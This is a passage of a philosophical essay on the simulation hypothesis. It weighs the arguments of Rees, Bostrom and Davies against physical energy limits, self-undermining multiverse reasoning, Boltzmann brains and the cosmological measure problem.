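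Rees uses "post-human" to mean a later phase of evolution, while Bostrom uses it to mean a level of technology. Humanity's descendants could reach that later phase without building giant computers. Rees also claims only that *some* universes will contain such computers, which could be true even if almost every civilisation fails to build one.

Rees says very little about the second proposition, that almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations. His remark that advanced beings could "rerun the past" suggests a possible motive for running them. In 2013, HuffPost UK reported him as saying that simulations on the scale of worlds or universes would be possible in a post-human world, "perhaps even likely". He doesn't ask whether the simulators would want to include people like us.

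Bostrom considers why advanced civilisations might not simulate their ancestors. They might all decide it is wrong to create people who suffer, but they would also need to stop anyone who disagreed. They might already know so much that the simulations would teach them nothing. They might regard games as an inefficient way to get pleasure compared with stimulating the brain directly. Bostrom finds none of these reasons decisive, because they would have to hold for nearly every civilisation, including its wealthy individuals.

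Rees's hedged views on the third proposition are broadly compatible with Bostrom's refusal to choose among the three, although Rees has never estimated how likely each one is.

### What a simulation has to contain

Rees imagines computers that simulate "a large fraction of an entire universe". Bostrom thinks this is far more than the simulators need. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and use crude, compressed versions of distant stars. They can fill in what someone sees through an electron microscope when that person looks. Computers inside the simulation, however, may need to be simulated continuously, because people can check their results. If someone noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

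The difference became important when an astrophysicist, Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated the physical cost of simulating our surroundings. He used two limits. The most information that a region can hold depends on its surface area, and a computer must spend a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases. That minimum rises with temperature, so he generously assumed a computer as cold as the radiation that fills space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. These are his results for three cases, with energy in ergs (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule):

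| What the computer simulates | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (ergs) |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^108 |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 | 3 × 10^59 |
| The Earth in reduced detail | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^35 |

A simulation in full detail would go down to the Planck length, about 10^-33 cm. The visible universe contains only about 2.7 × 10^78 ergs of energy, and simulating all of it at that scale would take more than 10^30 times as much. Simulating just the Earth in full detail would take about as much energy as converting a globular cluster of stars entirely into energy would release, and the simulators would need roughly that much again at every step.

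In the reduced version, Vazza set the level of detail at about 10^-21 cm, to match the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected passing through the Earth. The energy needed to store this version is only what the Sun gives out in about two minutes, but running it would be too slow. Each step would cover about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, and even a black hole used as the fastest possible computer would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (Vazza prints the lower figure as 14 million years, but his 4.2 × 10^13 seconds come to 1.3 million.)

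Bostrom replies that critiques which assume a comprehensive simulation "miss the point", because simulators need only make the world look real to the people inside it, much as a computer game draws only what the player can see. He adds that even if comprehensive simulations were possible, we would be unlikely to live in one, because the same computing power could run vastly more simplified ones.

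This is a good reply even to Vazza's least demanding case. To account for the neutrinos, a simulator could supply plausible readings at the detectors without tracking the planet's whole interior at 10^-21 cm. Vazza briefly considers simulating only brains. He concedes that his limits don't exclude a simulation of one person's brain, but says that a consistent world shared by many people "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the Earth once they do physical experiments. Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown (2026) published a commentary on *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* in the same journal. In an accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza asserts this escalation without arguing for it.

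They are right about that, but Bostrom hasn't shown how much computation a convincing shared world would need either. His estimate covers brains, and he admits in a footnote that simulating our computers might eventually take more computation than simulating our brains. He does have a lot of room for error, because one of his planet-sized computers could run a thousand ancestor-simulations in a year even if each needed two billion times the highest corrected figure for the brains alone.

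In a Mastodon post, Vazza (2026) stood by his result and said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, which exclude simulations run in entirely different universes.

Vazza's calculation bears more on Rees than on Bostrom, since Rees imagines simulating much of a universe. If Vazza is right, no computer in a universe like ours could do that in anything like full detail. Rees can still appeal to universes with other laws. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes with randomly altered constants and found some in which simulating Earth in reduced detail would be feasible, though he didn't try to establish whether life could exist in them. But if the simulators lived in such a universe, the motive Rees suggested would no longer apply, since people like us would not be part of their past.

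## Davies's opposite conclusion: a reason to doubt the multiverse

Paul Davies starts from nearly the same premises as Rees, that there are many universes and that civilisations in some of them can simulate conscious people. Rees concludes that we may live in a simulation, while Davies concludes that something is wrong with the multiverse hypothesis. Davies made his argument in two forms, and the one he published in 2004 is considerably stronger.

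### The reductio of April 2003

In *A Brief History of the Multiverse* (New York Times, 2003), Davies objects that nobody can test for infinitely many other universes, and that appealing to everything to explain one thing explains nothing. He then argues that some universes like ours will have civilisations that learn to simulate consciousness and eventually build whole virtual worlds, whose inhabitants won't know they are simulated. Each original world will have a "stupendous number" of virtual ones, so anyone who accepts the multiverse has no reason to expect our own world to be real. Davies calls this a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving something absurd from it.

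In his 2004 review, Davies writes that most physicists would regard a proliferation of fake universes (his name for simulated ones) as a reductio ad absurdum of the multiverse. In mathematics, a reductio ends in a contradiction, but Davies doesn't derive one. A multiverse in which most people live in simulations is strange but consistent, and Rees accepted the idea even though he found it "really disconcerting". The argument therefore works only for someone already sure that we don't live in a simulation, and Davies gives no separate reason to be sure.

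Davies also thinks it absurd that the multiverse brings back a creator, since cosmologists had adopted it partly to avoid one. That is awkward for anyone who had this motive, but it isn't evidence against other universes. Davies seems to have realised that the argument could be used either against the multiverse or in favour of a creator. In an article quoted in Club Troppo's *A sermon on Sunday* (2004), he concludes that the multiverse amounts to a naive deism, and remarks that many people would take this as a reductio of the multiverse "rather than as a justification of deism or theism".

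Davies also answers Rees by name in a mid-2004 *Sydney Morning Herald* article, quoted in the same blog post. He calls Rees "a staunch advocate of the multiverse theory" and repeats Rees's suggestion that we may be a simulation. Davies then argues "by simple statistics" that a random observer is most probably simulated. He and Rees agree on the steps of the argument but disagree about whether its conclusion is acceptable.

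### The premises besides the multiverse

Even if it were absurd to think that we live in a simulation, Davies's argument would show only that at least one of its premises is false. The multiverse is one premise, but the argument also assumes that simulators run enormous numbers of simulations, that computers can be conscious, and that we are typical observers.

Davies says that a universe with the right technology could simulate a "limitless number" of fake ones. He needs a claim this strong because adding more universes like the existing ones doesn't change the proportion of people who are simulated. But a finite computer can run only a limited number of simulations. Davies suggests that simulations may produce further simulations, but this doesn't raise the limit, because the computer at the bottom has to run them all. Bostrom expects simulators to stop their creations from using too much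 computing power. Unless the bottom level allows infinite computation, he says, most civilisations may be simulated and never run simulations of their own.

The cosmologist Don Page rejects a different premise, substrate-independence, which he calls the weakest assumption behind fake universes in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (Page 2007). In the theory he favours, each possible conscious experience corresponds to one precise mathematical operator on the quantum state of the world. Substrate-independence would require that operator to stay the same when one physical system replaces another, and he sees no reason why it should.

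Page compares believers in substrate-independence to the cargo cults of the South Pacific. During the Second World War, islanders saw aircraft bring cargo to newly built airfields, so they built airfields of their own, but no cargo came. The comparison works well against a machine that merely behaves like a person, but less well against Bostrom's proposal to copy the brain's processes down to individual synapses, which reproduces much more than outward appearances. Still, Page doesn't have to prove that simulated people lack consciousness. If they do lack it, Davies's argument against the multiverse fails, but so does Rees's reason to think that we might be simulated.

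*Against Self-Location* (2024) challenges the assumption that we are typical. It points out that no physical process randomly makes you either a real person or a simulated one, and argues that reason therefore doesn't require any particular degree of belief about which you are. On this view, someone who knows that most people are simulated can reasonably be confident of being simulated, or just as confident of being real. Davies's argument would then fail where it relies on a "randomly-selected observer", and Rees's would fail at the same point.

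Denying that we are typical could save the multiverse from Davies's objection, but it could also undermine the multiverse's account of the cosmological constant, which relies on the same assumption, as Janssen (2026) makes clear in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*. Anyone who gives up typicality to avoid concluding that we live in a simulation would have to explain why they can still assume it for the cosmological constant.

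### Does the multiverse undermine itself?

Davies's second version doesn't depend on simulation being absurd. It appears in his 2004 review, which cites Rees's essay, Barrow's *New Scientist* article and Bostrom's paper. Davies was moving towards it in a September 2003 *Guardian* article, which the website Captain Cynic (2003) reposted. He says there that simulators could create any "pseudo-laws" they liked and keep changing them, which would reduce science to a charade.

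The full argument runs as follows:

1. The physics we observe gives us reason to believe in a multiverse.
2. In a multiverse, most observers live in simulations, so we probably do too.
3. If we do, the physics we observe is the physics of a simulation, and we have no reason to think that it holds anywhere else.
4. We then lose our reason to believe in a multiverse.

Davies says that the multiverse hypothesis thus seems to contain, "Gödel-like, the elements of its own invalidity". The logician Kurt Gödel constructed a mathematical statement about its own unprovability. The comparison is loose, because Davies's argument threatens our evidence for the multiverse but doesn't show that the multiverse is false or even inconsistent. We could live in a simulation inside a real multiverse. Davies was still making the argument in 2015, when he told Kuhn that our physics can't lead us to multiple universes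 if it also leads to "a fake universe with fake physics".

Cosmologists have a similar problem with Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance out of empty space with false memories and usually vanish at once. If a universe lasts long enough, Boltzmann brains could vastly outnumber ordinary people. Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, distinguishes the primary evidence for a theory, such as a measurement, from our proximal evidence, which is mostly records and testimony about the measurement. He shows that if a theory implies we are probably mistaken about the primary evidence, that evidence doesn't support the theory.

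We can apply the same idea to Davies's argument with made-up numbers. Suppose a measurement is certain to give a particular result if there is a multiverse and has a 10% chance of giving it if there isn't. Our records show that result. In the table's last row, 999 people in 1,000 are simulated, and their simulators choose this result for the records 10% of the time, whether or not there is a multiverse outside the simulation.

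| Theory | Probability before | Chance of our records | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universe, no simulations | 33.3% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Multiverse, hardly anyone simulated | 33.3% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Multiverse, nearly everyone simulated | 33.3% | 10.09% | 8.4% |

Davies is right that the records don't favour a multiverse full of simulated people over a single universe. But they strongly favour a multiverse with few simulated people, which raises the total probability of a multiverse from 67% to 92%. Davies would presumably delete the middle row, because he thinks a multiverse makes fake universes "all but inevitable". The two remaining theories would then stay at about 50% each, and physics would provide almost no support for the multiverse. His argument therefore depends on whether most people in a multiverse would be simulated, which neither he nor Rees establishes.

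The last row also assumes that the simulators' choices don't depend on their own physics. If they were reconstructing their past, as Rees suggests, they would have a reason to copy their physics into the simulation, and our records could still be good evidence about the world outside. Davies's third step is more convincing if the simulators invent laws for fun.

### What Bostrom's reply saves

Bostrom faces the same difficulty, since his estimates of computing power come from physics that might be simulated. He credits a 2004 manuscript by F. Besnard with a version of the objection. He replies that if we live in a simulation, the underlying reality permits simulations, and the third proposition of his trilemma is true. If we don't, our evidence about computers is sound and his original reasoning holds. In either case, at least one of the three propositions is true.

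This reply works if the third proposition means only that we live in a simulation. But Bostrom's formula supports the stronger claim that nearly all people like us do. Suppose computing power is so scarce in the underlying reality that its inhabitants have run only one small simulation, and we are in it. We would then be simulated even though most people were not, and most civilisations might still have survived and wanted to run simulations. The numerical versions of all three propositions could therefore be false, so the reply does not quite save the trilemma in that form.

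Rees can use the same reasoning. Either we live in a simulation or our physics is sound. If sound physics points to a varied multiverse, some universes probably have the potential to simulate worlds. Davies can't refute Rees's other conditional, that we are probably simulated if simulations outnumber universes, by casting doubt on our physics, because that conditional doesn't rely on it.

Rees can't recover the multiverse as an explanation of fine-tuning this way. If we live in a simulation, we can infer only that the underlying reality contains a suitable computer and whatever built it, and a single universe could contain both. Barrow also notes that simulators "can engineer anthropic fine-tunings". Mizrahi, in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Simulation Hypothesis*, accordingly treats simulation as a separate explanation of fine-tuning, alongside the multiverse and a divine designer.

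The multiverse is a minority explanation among physicists. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 19.9% of about 1,660 respondents said that anthropic selection in a multiverse explains the constants, while 26% called them brute facts that need no explanation. Simulation wasn't a listed answer, although "an intelligent designer", which 8.9% chose, might cover it.

### Whether a simulation would show flaws

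If simulated worlds looked different from real ones, we could check which kind we live in instead of relying on counting. Barrow suggests that they might. He points out that Disney animates light reflecting off a lake using rules of thumb rather than calculating the light's behaviour from quantum theory. The result looks right unless someone examines it closely. Simulators might take similar shortcuts. Even conscientious ones might not fully understand their own laws of nature, so small errors would build up until the simulators had to patch the program.

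Barrow expects two kinds of evidence from this. Supposed constants might drift slowly, and the laws of nature might occasionally seem to break when an error-correcting code fixed a problem. For the first, he cites a 2001 paper he co-authored, which reported evidence that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has changed over cosmic time. But a drifting constant could also mean that physicists had missed a natural law, so it would be weak evidence of a programmer.

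Simulators might also leave a deliberate message. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) mentions speculation that one could be hidden in the constants of nature or in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. It says a 2020 paper rebutted the suggestion about the radiation.

Page says we haven't observed any of Barrow's glitches, and jokes that he would expect even more chaos if the posthuman equivalent of today's teenagers did much of the simulating. The absence of glitches is some evidence against living in a badly made simulation, but little evidence against living in a well-made one, because, as Bostrom argues, advanced simulators could hide their mistakes. Bostrom would also attribute reported glitches to ordinary human error, even if we do live in a simulation.

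Davies's argument can't be answered in the way that Page (2017) answers the problem of Boltzmann brains. The physicist Sean Carroll recommends rejecting theories in which such brains dominate because the theories are "cognitively unstable", meaning that they undermine the evidence for themselves. Page argues in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that no special rule is needed. Nearly all Boltzmann brains would have jumbled experiences, so our orderly ones already count heavily against those theories. But people in a well-made simulation would have experiences as orderly as ours, so the orderliness of our experiences isn't evidence against our being in one.

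A more radical response is to stop counting observers when judging a theory. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that people who begin with a suitable preference for simple explanations will consider themselves ordinary observers even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. It therefore does not penalize a theory for predicting them. It is less clear whether this would help with simulated people, since they too live in a world with simple, regular laws.

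### Counting people in an infinite ensemble

So far the argument has assumed that we can say what fraction of people are simulated. Rees makes this especially difficult because his essay describes our universe as part of something infinite that contains "many replicas of us", and then treats that infinite universe as one member of an infinite ensemble of different ones. Davies estimates in his review that eternal inflation would put an exact copy of Earth about 10^(10^29) cm away. If every person has endless copies, infinitely many people have experiences that exactly match yours.

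An infinite population has no fixed ratio of simulated to real people. Call the real people R1, R2, R3 and so on, and the simulated people S1, S2, S3 and so on. They can be listed in this order:

R1, S1, S2, S3, R2, S4, S5, S6, R3, …

Three out of every four people on this list are simulated. But the same people can also be listed like this:

S1, R1, R2, R3, S2, R4, R5, R6, S3, …

Now only one in four is simulated, although both lists contain exactly the same people. The hundredth simulated person, for example, is 134th on the first list and 397th on the second. Other orders could give any fraction, so "most people are simulated" means nothing until we have a reason to prefer one order.

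Bostrom left infinite worlds out of his original paper, but he proposes a solution in his FAQ. Choose a point in spacetime and draw a sphere of radius *R* around it. Work out what fraction of the observations inside are of the kind you are interested in, then let the sphere grow. The value that this fraction approaches is how typical those observations are:

typicality of A = limit of f(A) as R → ∞

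If we might be simulated, Bostrom starts the sphere at the location of the computer running our simulation, at the bottom level of reality, and expands it there. This gives a sensible answer in a universe that is much the same everywhere. If every large region has about nine simulated people for each real one, the simulated fraction settles at 90% wherever the sphere starts. In a less uniform universe, the starting point could affect the answer, and we don't know where that computer is or whether it exists. Defining a sphere in spacetime also requires a further choice, because under relativity observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances and times.

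The rule can't compare universes that share no space, because a growing sphere never leaves the space it started in. Davies's review describes one such case, Lee Smolin's theory that black holes produce "baby" universes which later become disconnected from their parents. If 90% of people are simulated in one kind of universe and 10% in another, the overall figure could be anywhere between the two, depending on how much weight each kind gets. Bostrom can avoid this problem because his argument needs only one universe, but Rees can't because he compares simulations with a whole ensemble.

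The bubble universes of eternal inflation do share a space, so a sphere could in principle reach from one to another. But cosmologists still disagree about how to count what is inside the sphere. They call this the measure problem, and Janssen describes it as unsolved.

The choice of measure could decide whether simulated people are in the majority. One simple method is to count everything that exists up to a certain time, then move that time later and later. Because new universes form at a rapidly increasing rate, young ones always vastly outnumber old ones, which cosmologists call the youngness problem. This method favours real people because simulators need time to build their computers. Suppose the number of universes grows a thousandfold every century, and civilisations begin running simulations 1,000 years after reaching our stage. At any cut-off, about 10^30 civilisations will have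 reached our stage for each one that has begun simulating. Even if each simulating civilisation had run 10^20 simulations of its history, real people would outnumber simulated ones by ten billion to one. Following a fixed set of universes through their whole histories could instead give simulated people an overwhelming majority.

Recent work shows how much these choices can matter in physics. Guleryuz (2026), in *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship*, considers regions where inflation has ended and asks what share of their volume kept inflating past a certain deadline. When inflation is eternal, the total volume is infinite, and the share approaches 100% under some cut-offs but becomes very small under another. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) says that an infinite multiverse makes the measure problem worse and weakens inflation's predictive power.

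*Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) is more optimistic and says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. It adds that the problem is less severe in its own model, where every region ends up with the same physics, than in models with several disconnected vacuum states. Rees faces the more severe problem because he needs regions with different physics.

The measure problem also weakens Rees's original case for the multiverse. *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) compares our universe to a royal flush, which somebody is bound to get if enough hands are dealt. Without a measure, however, we can't calculate the odds of a universe like ours as we can for a royal flush.

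Davies says that fake universes "greatly outnumber" real ones in a multiverse that may be infinite. If there are infinitely many of both, he can't show this without a measure, which is a rule for comparing their proportions. Until someone supplies one, an infinite multiverse doesn't imply that we are probably simulated, so Davies can't use that conclusion as a reason to doubt the multiverse.
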